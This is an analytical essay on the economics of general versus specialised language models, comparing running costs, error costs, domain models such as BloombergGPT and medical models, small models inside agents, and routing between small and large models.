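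The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this cost will last. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning models, he says, mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so customers have to pay for those outputs each time they want the benefit. A developer can spread its training bill over more users, but each task still requires the same number of tokens. Ord also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns, based on a chart of school mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in computation at the time of use raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half as much. Since each further hundredfold adds about the same amount, matching the first gain would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much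 reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that customers pay these costs at every use but disputes that they stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

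Epoch AI also distrusts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis and better training methods have probably appeared since. It admits that its own estimate has weaknesses too. Benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of distilled models, which are often more brittle in other work, and below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable general assistant however well its developer distils it. As the price of a given level of ability falls, a customer with a fixed need, such as sorting invoices, pays less every year, but one who always wants the newest ability may pay high running costs indefinitely.

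*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, adds that a model may cost more to run only because it is doing larger tasks. If a model does a $50 piece of human work for $5 and later does a $500 piece for $50, it still costs a tenth as much as a person. The worrying case is a model that improves only by spending a growing share of what a person would charge, since that can't continue past the human price. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its charts use invented data. One reader suggested testing the claim by checking whether the cost of tasks was doubling faster than their length.

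The useful figure for a buyer choosing between models is the cost per correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A small model that costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 5 per cent of the time costs 20 cents per correct answer, while a large one that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right 80 per cent of the time costs 12.5 cents. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compared models this way and found that lightweight models were cheapest for basic calculation, large ones for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems, despite their higher cost per token.

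A developer can also give a small model several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how to train a model that customers will use this way. With both the training budget and the budget per answer fixed, the best model was much smaller, and trained for much longer, than Hoffmann's formula recommends. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for large ones are extrapolations.

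Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run tests on 70 versions of a function, but a lawyer doesn't want to read 70 versions of a contract. Roberts and colleagues also found that models trained for so long were harder to fine-tune, though small models kept their advantage. *Large language models aren't trained enough*, a forum post, argues that expected use should determine how long a developer trains a model. One commenter replied that a system that has to learn new tasks from very little data may need to be larger than running costs alone would justify, which fits Hernandez and colleagues' results on transfer.

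## Why would a buyer pay for abilities a single job does not need?

According to the generality argument, buyers often recover the extra price of a general model because its wider abilities make it easier to set up and prevent failures that they did not foresee. A company that wants software to sort invoices may therefore do better with a general model that costs more per invoice than a specialised one, even though it has no use for the model's ability to explain chemistry.

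### One interface for every task

To switch tasks, a GPT-3 customer could replace "Translate English to French" with another plain instruction instead of learning a second service's commands. A firm with ten language tasks has nine fewer sets of commands to learn. But a firm that only translates gains little, because its programmer writes the command once and the software repeats it millions of times. Plain instructions therefore matter most to people who type their own requests and to firms with many low-volume tasks.

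Instructions in plain language also produce less predictable results than a fixed command. A translation service returns only a translation, but a general model may add a remark. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared 61 models on medical tests and had to write a program to recognise correct answers in unexpected formats. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for something short. Small models and medically fine-tuned ones failed to follow such instructions more often, so specialising a language model does not restore the reliability of a fixed command.

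Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that a simple interface moves complexity elsewhere instead of removing it. One example is Debrief, a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that summarises a client meeting, drafts a follow-up email and updates the client's record within about 40 seconds. The adviser sees three results in a browser, while the bank maintains data pipelines, searchable document stores and risk controls, with a group of specialists to oversee them. Three narrow systems would also need controls, possibly a separate set for each, so this cost doesn't clearly count against the general model. The paper offers a framework and does not measure this cost.

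A plain-language interface doesn't require one model to do all the work either. A small language model could read each request and pass it to a dedicated translator or summariser, and the customer would still type into the same box. This arrangement fails only when nobody has built a narrow system for the request.

### Tasks nobody planned for

Garfinkel gave this uncertainty as one of his reasons to expect generality. A buyer of narrow systems who meets a new task has to find a system that fits it, or pay for a new one, and then switch. Suppose a firm pays P more per year for a general model, and each unplanned task would otherwise cost it s in staff time and delay. The general model is cheaper if the firm has more than P/s unplanned tasks per year. With a premium of $2,000 and a cost of $500 per task, the threshold is four tasks a year. An office whose staff bring their own questions to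 the model could exceed that in a morning, while a factory that only uses a camera to check one part for cracks may never have that many unplanned tasks in a year.

The value of these extra abilities depends on how uncertain a buyer is about its future tasks, rather than on how many tasks it has. A firm with fifty stable tasks can plan for all of them. When an unplanned task arises, a general model helps only if it does the task well enough to be useful, and the user may not be able to tell whether it has. The model will usually attempt a task even if it does it badly, whereas a firm that lacks a narrow system for the task can at least see that it lacks one.

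### Joining narrow systems together

Garfinkel's other point was that separate systems cost something to coordinate. Three people who cook a meal together spend some of their effort deciding who does what and keeping track of each other's progress. Software has similar costs. To handle a telephone complaint, a firm might use one system to transcribe the call, a second to identify the product, a third to find the relevant policy, a fourth to draft a reply and a fifth to translate it. If each is right 98 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole chain is right

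0.98⁵ = 90.4 per cent

of the time. Handovers also lose information. A transcript drops the caller's tone of voice, which might have changed the reply.

A general model that works through the same five steps can also make a mistake at each one, but it has access to the original complaint throughout and may correct an earlier error. Narrow systems are easier to test one at a time, and when a reply is wrong, an engineer can find the step that caused it. A firm that has to account for its errors may therefore accept the extra work of coordinating several narrow systems.

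Garfinkel also thought a defender of Drexler would reply that AI may eventually automate so much of AI research that it can quickly build new narrow systems whenever someone needs them, and coordinate them well. Unplanned tasks and handovers would then cause few problems. He was unsure whether he found this convincing in the long run.

The reply works well for tasks that repeat. If an automated engineer can build a good invoice sorter in an hour for $50, a firm with a million invoices has little reason to keep sorting them with a general model. For a question that someone asks once, an hour is too long and $50 is too much. A system that can read an unfamiliar request, decide what to build and check the result also needs broad competence itself. Drexler's picture includes services that coordinate other services and develop new ones. Firms may therefore use general models to build specialised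 systems rather than to do each job directly, but they would still need general models.

### The unusual case

Even one job contains cases that its description leaves out. An invoice sorter will receive credit notes, handwritten bills and the occasional letter from a lawyer. Suppose a specialised model handles 99 per cent of ordinary documents correctly but only 20 per cent of unusual ones, while a general model manages 97 and 80 per cent. If a share u of the documents is unusual, their overall success rates are

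0.99(1 − u) + 0.20u and 0.97(1 − u) + 0.80u.

These are equal when u = 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2 per cent. Above that share, the general model does better overall, though it is worse at the job as the buyer described it.

Medical imaging provides some evidence of this pattern. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that specialist models performed poorly on rare kinds of scan, where general models were a workable alternative. Similarly, Cohere's adapted translation model lost more than half its score in Egyptian Arabic. How strong the argument is for a particular job depends on u, which buyers seldom know before they start.

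### What does a failure cost?

The cost per correct answer, which divides the price of an attempt by its chance of success, suits work in which the buyer notices a failure and can simply try again. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that putting the same question to a model again does not reliably produce the right answer. They charge each error with its consequences instead. In its simplest form, their measure is

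cost of a task = price + (1 − success rate) × loss from a failure.

Suppose a general model charges $0.10 and succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a specialised one charges $0.01 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and each failure costs the buyer $5. Then

- general model: $0.10 + 0.02 × $5 = $0.20
- specialised model: $0.01 + 0.05 × $5 = $0.26

The general model is the better buy here at ten times the price, even though the specialised one costs nearly ten times less per correct answer. The general model is cheaper overall whenever an error costs the buyer more than $3, which is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rates ($0.09/0.03). A wrongly labelled holiday photo costs its owner much less than that, but a payment to the wrong supplier may cost much more.

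Zellinger and Thomson estimate the loss from a wrong medical diagnosis at $333, which is a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 multiplied by the roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the full loss is presumably higher.

Zellinger and Thomson also tested six language models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others but made far fewer mistakes. They were worth the extra cost if a mistake lost the buyer more than $0.01, according to the paper's summary, or $0.20, according to its detailed results. Both amounts are small, since five minutes of a person's time to redo a task costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour. When Zellinger and Thomson also put a price on waiting, the break-even point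 rose to $10 or more. They conclude that firms automating meaningful work should normally use the most powerful model available.

The experiment does not fully support that advice. All six models were general, so the results show that accuracy is worth paying for but not whether breadth is. By the same formula, a specialised model would be the better choice if it were more accurate, even if it cost more.

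A buyer can also use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes only its low-confidence questions to a stronger one. In these tests, sending everything to the strong model was usually better once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cascade that began with the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which was unusually good at judging its own answers. That cascade stayed ahead in most scenarios even when an error cost $10,000, although the same Llama model also graded the answers, which may have slightly inflated its results. Unusual cases are therefore a weaker reason to buy a general model if the specialised one can recognise them.

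### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In early 2023 the evidence on accuracy seemed to favour models built for a whole field. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million parameters clearly beat general models given only instructions and examples. Bloomberg's applications were mostly financial, and in *BloombergGPT* (2023) Wu, İrsoy and colleagues judged from earlier results that general models could not replace specialised ones.

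"BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance" describes a model with 50.6 billion parameters, trained on 569 billion tokens. These came from a dataset of 709 billion tokens, 51 per cent of them from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected. Training used 512 Nvidia chips for about 53 days, which would have cost about $2.6 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The model averaged 62.5 out of 100 on five public financial tests. BLOOM, a general model with three and a half times as many parameters and more than twice the training computation, averaged 54.4.

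OpenAI released GPT-4 in the month Bloomberg published these results. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave it the same five tests in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about figures in company reports | 43.4 | 76.5 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or asset | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 51.1 | 86 |
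| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 |

GPT-4 won four of the five, with the widest margins on news sentiment and on questions that required arithmetic. BloombergGPT was better at finding names, though small models trained for a single task beat both models on names and headlines. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper, so the two models did not receive identical prompts.

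Training on financial text may still have helped, since BloombergGPT had beaten general models of roughly its own generation and budget. But if GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, OpenAI had spent dozens of times as much as Bloomberg, and it could recover the money from customers in every industry. A developer building a model for one field has to match that spending from that field's revenue alone, or rely on its data to make up the difference.

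### Med-PaLM and a better prompt

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. The fine-tuned model scored 86.5 per cent on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. OpenAI's GPT-4, with five worked examples in its prompt, scored 81.4 per cent. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to close this gap without changing any of GPT-4's parameters. The researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

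The method, Medprompt, starts with practice questions and their correct answers. GPT-4 writes an explanation for each one, and the program discards any explanation that leads to the wrong answer. For each exam question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them, with their explanations, into the prompt. It asks GPT-4 the exam question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

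With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2 per cent on MedQA and made 27 per cent fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. It led on eight of nine medical tests and tied on the other. It needed five model calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2 used as many as 44. Prompts containing GPT-4's own explanations scored 86.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for otherwise similar prompts containing explanations that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt raised scores about as much in law, accounting and other non-medical subjects as it did in medicine.

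The general model won with some adaptation. GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt had lost to the field model on MedQA, and Medprompt still depended on medical questions with known answers. In the efficiency argument's terms, the adaptation cost, aᵢ, was small and involved no further training. Shuffling answer options does not help a doctor who wants a letter written, and Nori and colleagues warned against reading examination scores as evidence of value in practice.

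### Do medical models still have an advantage?

More recent tests have had mixed results. Warner and colleagues ranked models by win rate, or how often a model beats the others across a set of tests. They separated tests with checkable answers from open-ended tasks, which other language models graded.

| Model | Kind | Checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General | 0.663 | 0.471 |
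| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.626 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | General | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3, 235 billion | Medical, adapted from Qwen3 | 0.598 | 0.568 |

General models led both rankings, but Baichuan M3 came third on open-ended work, ahead of Claude and Gemini. It was cheaper to run than the Qwen model it was built on because it used fewer reasoning tokens. Most of the medical models beat the general models they came from. MedGemma, Google's medical version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, raised the win rate on checkable answers from 0.461 to 0.502. But a general Qwen3 reasoning model with 14 billion parameters reached 0.544, so a buyer would have gained more from choosing a better general model than from medical training.

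The advantage also varies with the kind of work. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2, and did especially well on multiple-choice questions. But it scored 81.7 per cent on plans for managing a patient's care, well behind the leading general models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of medical research, found a significant difference between the medical and general models in only one of the pairs it compared.

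*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent win for a field-specific product. The study took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool, and had 149 practising doctors compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's lead was larger for the quality of its sources, at 38.8 points.

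OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and about half the doctors had accounts with it. It still led, by a smaller margin, among doctors without accounts and on questions from HealthBench, a public test. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and say general models could serve similar purposes. The result is good evidence for a specialised product but weaker evidence for a specialised model underneath it.

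Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites two relevant studies. Going by their titles, the first found that general models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and the second is an objection that limited benchmarks constrain that conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about whether exam-style tests or doctors' own questions better represent what the buyer wants.

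Evidence from law and finance is thinner. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a *Financial Times* article, describes a legal version of Kimi 2.6, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, that matched leading general models at an eleventh of the cost. It also describes a hedge fund that trained a model on how its investment staff work. That model made almost 30 per cent fewer errors than the leading general models, reportedly at a fourteenth of the cost. CMS does not explain how either firm measured cost or errors. If the legal result is right, the buyer gained from specialising but still used a very large model.

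### How long does a specialised model have to repay its cost?

A specialised model that is better today still has to earn back its development cost before a new general model overtakes it. If it costs K to build, saves s per task and handles v tasks a day, that takes K/(vs) days.

In the earlier example, a loss of $1 per failure would make the specialised model 6 cents cheaper per task than the general one. At 20,000 tasks a day, this saves $1,200 a day, so the firm needs 500 days to recover a development cost of $600,000. If a new general model eliminates the advantage after a year, the firm will have recovered only $438,000. If the advantage instead shrinks steadily to nothing over that year, the total saving is half as much, or $219,000 (vsT/2 for a period of T days).

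BloombergGPT spent almost no time ahead of general models on four of its five public tests. Baichuan M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, beat the older Qwen model it was built from, but a newer general Qwen model of similar size narrowly beat it on tasks with checkable answers. Baichuan M2 stayed ahead on open-ended tasks. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested 95 models on clinical text, attributes the weakness of medical models partly to the outdated general models they were built from.

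Adapting each new general model costs far less than repeating BloombergGPT's training run, but whether this restores the specialised model's advantage depends on where that advantage came from. Every developer can use public medical papers, so the next general model may already have been trained on them. CMS expects the hedge fund's advantage to last longer because it came from private information and professional judgement that general developers cannot obtain. But the fund needs its staff to keep contributing what they know, and they may hesitate if they think the model will replace them.

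Obsolescence discourages firms from building specialised models more than it drives existing ones out of use. A firm that has spent K on a specialised model cannot recover the money by switching, so it should keep the model as long as its running cost plus expected losses from failure are lower than the new model's. If failures on the task cost little, the firm could keep using the old model for years after a general model has surpassed it.

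## Which jobs do small specialised models do better or more cheaply?

A model built for a whole field, such as medicine or finance, has to compete with every new general model. A small specialised model has a better chance on a single step that a program repeats thousands of times a day, such as copying the supplier's name from an invoice into a database. As long as the step stays the same, the buyer gains little from a large model's other abilities, and the large model may cost more, respond more slowly or offer less privacy.

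### The steps inside an agent

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by calling a language model many times, for example to decide which tool to use next or to summarise what the last tool returned. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, so agents should send them to small models by default and call a large one only when needed. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

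The argument for using small models in agents starts with how programmers build them. A programmer takes a general model, writes a long prompt that limits it to one small job, and needs its answer in the exact format the next piece of software expects. The firm therefore pays for a wide range of abilities and also for the programmer's work to restrict them. A small model fine-tuned on that one job, always in the same format, should make fewer formatting mistakes.

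An agent's calls to a large model also provide data for training small models to take over some of its tasks. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording every call, removing private information, grouping similar requests and fine-tuning a small model on each group. As a rule of thumb, they consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough. The firm then repeats the process as its work changes. Since the recorded answers come from the large model, the small one starts by imitating part of what the large one does, much as Tencent's 7-billion-parameter translator learned from larger models.

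Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and arithmetic needed for one with 70 to 175 billion. They took this figure from a survey and several web articles rather than measuring it. The 2N rule gives a similar range for dense models, since 70/7 = 10 and 175/7 = 25. The gap is smaller for a mixture of experts such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses only about five times as many parameters per token as a dense 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate also leaves out utilisation, which is often lower for a specialised model.

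Their other estimate concerns how many calls a small model could take over in three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and tester | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows that the user defines | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots | 70% |

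Belcak and colleagues based these percentages on their own judgement of what each agent uses its model for. They counted routine work, such as boilerplate code and repeated clicks, as replaceable, and left most planning and debugging to the large model. They did not swap any models or run the agents to check.

If a small model takes over a share q of the calls at 1/k of the cost, the new bill is

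1 − q + q/k

times the old one. With the lowest estimates, q = 0.4 and k = 10, the bill falls by 36 per cent. With the highest, q = 0.7 and k = 30, it falls by 68 per cent. But this assumes that every call costs the same, and planning and debugging probably take more tokens than filling in a template. If the replaceable 70 per cent of calls account for only 30 per cent of the cost, the saving is 29 per cent at most.

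### Objections to small models in agents

The most familiar objection to small models is that, under scaling laws, the larger of two models from the same generation performs better, even on a narrow language task. Belcak and colleagues reply that those laws come from comparing models of one design without fine-tuning, and that a small model is cheap enough to use more tokens for reasoning. They add that agents break problems into steps too simple for broad understanding to matter. That argument is convincing for a step such as filling in a form, but less so for breaking up the problem, which may be the hardest part and which Belcak and colleagues often leave to a large model.

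They are less confident about a second objection, that a central service running one general model can keep its machines busier and spread the cost of its engineers over more customers. Better scheduling software and falling set-up costs may weaken this advantage, but they concede "the jury is still out". They also accept that large models have a head start, because firms have already built data centres and software around them.

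Nvidia, whose research site hosts the paper, invited critics to write in and promised to publish the correspondence. The first letter it published, in July 2025, was friendly. The writer added that many banks and other companies have another reason to prefer small models, because they cannot send confidential data to an outside service.

In a more demanding check, *Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026) tested 27 open models, nearly all below 10 billion parameters, on questions from 20 financial datasets. Each model worked alone, then as an agent with tools such as a calculator and web search, and then as a team of three specialised agents under a supervisor. A task counted as complete if the system returned a valid response without crashing or running out of time.

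| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99.67% | 2,356 | 12.4 |
| One agent with tools | 79.92% | 8,040 | 23.3 |
| Supervisor and three agents | 72.01% | 14,618 | 22.8 |

The single agent gave the best answers overall, but one task in five failed. Some agents ran out of room for text, and in the teams the supervisor often failed to hand the task over. So a firm cannot put an off-the-shelf small model into an agent and expect it to work reliably. The experiment does not refute Belcak and colleagues, because Wang and Brorsson did not fine-tune the models and also made them do the planning. They also did not test a large model in the same agents, so some of the failures may come from the surrounding software.

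### Relation extraction with half a billion parameters

Comparisons between small and large models can easily favour one side unless they tune both models, count the cost of labelled examples and upkeep, and allow for the chance that the task will change. Three comparisons from 2026 each leave out some of these steps.

The most careful study is *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* by Christou and Tsoumakas (2026). In their task, the model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list, such as "founded" or "born in". They fine-tuned five small models on up to 200,000 labelled examples per run, using one consumer graphics card. The table gives average F1 scores across seven general tests. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the relations and is usually right about those it reports.

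| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned for the task | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Yes | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | Yes | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa | 0.125 billion | Yes, separately for each test | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | No | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | No | 0.662 |

Each prompt for the two small language models in the table included two worked examples, while the prompts for GPT-5.4 and Claude included none. When Christou and Tsoumakas trained and tested the half-billion-parameter model without examples, it scored 0.714, only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. The 3-billion-parameter Llama still scored 0.821 without examples and beat both large models on all seven tests.

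Most of the advantage therefore came from fine-tuning, which the large models did not get. The large models also ran at default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning. A large model tuned on the same examples might not have done much better than the small tuned one. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.824, no better than the half-billion-parameter one, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

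Tuning also teaches a model how a particular dataset uses its labels, which a model not tuned on that dataset has to guess. The small models' lead was widest on a set of fiction labelled by GPT-4o, where the best of them scored 0.76 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. On biographies, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83. Following labelling conventions is different from understanding the text better, but it is still an advantage, because a business may well want its own conventions followed exactly.

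Christou and Tsoumakas used existing training labels, so they did not have to pay for them, and they did not estimate the cost of upkeep. They also fixed the lists of relations in advance. A firm that adds a relation can edit a general model's prompt within minutes, but it may need to label new examples to retrain a small model.

### Accuracy from half a billion to 72 billion parameters

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, compared 16 open models on five standard tests without tuning any of them for the study. They combined accuracy, speed, memory use and delay into one score:

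score = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^(1/4)

Each quantity is scaled from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, so lower memory use and shorter delays score higher. Small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, got the highest score on every task.

The formula makes this result very likely. Three of its four parts reward small size, and a model that comes last on any part scores zero overall. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was the most accurate model on a test of common sense, but its overall score was zero. A buyer would learn more from the accuracy figures alone, which are given here for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

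| Task | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 92% | 89% | 89% |
| Elementary science questions | 63% | 88% | 94% |
| Common sense: how a passage continues | 39% | 55% | 68% |
| Questions about a passage | 30% | 72% | 80% |
| School mathematics problems | 38% | 70% | 81% |

The smallest model sorts film reviews as well as any other, so using a larger one wastes money. On the other tasks, accuracy still rises with size, though much more slowly after 3 billion parameters. In mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model produced about 90 times as many tokens per second on each chip as the largest model. But if the largest model costs a tenth of a cent more per question, its extra 11 percentage points of accuracy are worth paying for when a wrong answer costs at least about a cent.

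The study compared general models of different sizes, without tuning any of them, and left out labelling and upkeep costs. Its results support using small models for easy, fixed tasks but provide little evidence about specialised models.

### Two hours of DOOM

The most lopsided result comes from *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, by Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026). One of them played the 1993 shooting game for about two hours, recording 31,000 moments and the keys he pressed at each. They trained a network of 1.3 million parameters on these recordings to choose among the same four actions: shoot, move forward, turn left and turn right. The network received each scene as a grid of characters showing brightness, along with the distance to each point.

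The small specialised model killed 178 enemies in ten games. Four general language models, given the same information as text, killed a total of 13 in 28 games. The small model took 31 milliseconds to choose an action on an ordinary processor. The language models took between 0.6 and 13 seconds, by which time the enemy had moved.

When Golchinfar and colleagues slowed the pace, so that each decision covered about half a second of play, the small model killed ten enemies in ten games and the language models killed six in 28. The small model was still ahead, but most of its huge lead had depended on speed. Nobody had tuned the language models for the game. They could have processed screenshots, but they received the picture as characters, and their tokenisers tend to merge characters in ways that destroy the picture. Their prompt also contained no instruction to kill enemies, and one of them,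 GPT-4o-mini, mostly turned on the spot and never killed any.

Labelling took only two hours of one person's time. But the game had a single arena, and the researchers trained and tested the small model in it with the same display settings. They acknowledge that other levels would need more training data. The result is good evidence that a tiny specialised model can do a fast, fixed control task that a general language model is too slow to attempt, but we can infer little from it about which would learn a new game more cheaply.

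### How much work does a small model need?

Suppose labelling and training cost K, the model stays useful for T years, and upkeep costs m per year. If each request costs s less than it would with a general model of the same quality, the small model is cheaper when its yearly volume exceeds

(K/T + m)/s.

Suppose a firm pays $10,000 for 200,000 labels at 5 cents each, spends $5,000 a year on upkeep, and saves a tenth of a cent per request. If the model lasts two years, the firm needs 10 million requests a year to break even, or about 27,000 a day. A large email provider would reach 10 million in minutes, while an accountant's office might never reach it. If the task changes every six months and the firm has to label everything again, the threshold rises to 25 million requests a year.

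Cheap labels make a specialised model less expensive, but the firm still has to pay for upkeep. Even if it already has the examples and pays just $500 for training, it needs over 5 million requests a year to break even, nearly all of them to cover upkeep. Upkeep includes noticing when the model starts to fail, collecting new examples and testing the replacement. Customers who rent a general model share the cost of some of that work.

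Speed can justify a small model at lower volumes. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Nvidia's B300 chip. With one user, the chip produced a token every 2.15 milliseconds and used 994 millijoules per token. Batching requests from 16 users cut this to 347 millijoules per token, but each user waited about three times as long. A service that needs fast responses therefore gives up part of the energy saving from batching.

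Manohararajah and Thangarasa have designed a chip for models of this size, which they want to sell as a companion to the processors that run large models. They have not yet built it, so their claims about its speed are based on simulation. They intend it for small models that screen requests for safety, draft tokens for a large model to check, or choose an agent's next tool. The first two jobs usually support a large model that writes the final answer, so demand for these small models grows with the use of large ones.

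### Phones, banks and places without a network

Some buyers cannot use a large model at any price. A farm machine may have no internet connection, and a hospital's rules may forbid sending records to another company. Wang and Brorsson describe a similar problem in finance, where privacy rules restrict the use of outside services for sensitive data. A major bank can build its own cluster for large models, but a regional bank or small fund usually cannot, so it is limited to models below about 10 billion parameters.

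Many small models fit easily on hardware these buyers already own. Christou and Tsoumakas estimate that their half-billion-parameter model needs about half a gigabyte after compression and takes 0.18 seconds per sentence on a desktop processor. Running the model locally keeps the text away from an outside provider, though they note that logs and poorly secured disks can still leak it.

Running a model on a customer's phone also shifts costs to the customer, who has bought the chip and pays for the electricity, so extra use costs the developer almost nothing. Low utilisation matters much less too, because the phone would otherwise be idle. For a developer with a free app and millions of users, these savings could be a stronger reason to shrink a model than any difference in cloud computing prices.

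Limited memory and the lack of a network are reasons to make a model small, but they don't require it to be narrow. A developer who wants to offer many functions on one device still has a reason to make the model general. Fifty specialised models of half a gigabyte each would take up 25 gigabytes of a phone's storage, while one small general model with fifty adapters could take far less. Breadth may reduce quality only slightly. Christou and Tsoumakas found that models trained on both general and literary text scored, on average across five base models, two to three points lower out of 100 than those trained on only one kind.

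### Sending only the hard requests to a large model

A firm can use both small and large models by adding a router, a program that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, recommends this arrangement for agents, with large models kept for problems that need multi-step reasoning, judgements that affect safety and work that draws on very long texts.

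If the small model costs 1 unit per request, the large one costs 10, and a share h of requests goes to the large one, the average cost is

- router: (1 − h) + 10h
- cascade: 1 + 10h

The cascade costs slightly more than the router because it tries the small model on every request before passing some to the large one. When a fifth of requests are hard, the router costs 2.8 units and the cascade 3, about 70 per cent less than sending everything to the large model. When three-fifths are hard, the saving falls to 36 per cent with the router and 30 per cent with the cascade. These figures exclude the cost of running the router. They also don't account for its mistakes, since the small model may give a wrong answer to a hard request.

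Measured savings vary widely. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) matched the best single model on three sets of questions using a cascade of commercial models that cost 59 to 98 per cent less. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) reports that routing between a strong and a weak model more than halved costs in some tests without reducing quality. Both systems learned from examples of good and bad answers, so a firm with unusual requests may have to collect its own examples. The savings also depend on the price gap between the models, which was very wide when GPT-4 was new. Zellinger and Thomson found that the savings can disappear when errors are expensive.

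Chen and colleagues mostly chose among general models, as did Ong and colleagues, so their savings are a reason to use the largest model less often but provide little evidence about specialised models. If routing sends four-fifths of requests elsewhere, the large model's developer has to recover the training cost F from a fifth as many uses, and must charge more for each or accept less revenue. It can avoid this problem by also selling the small model.

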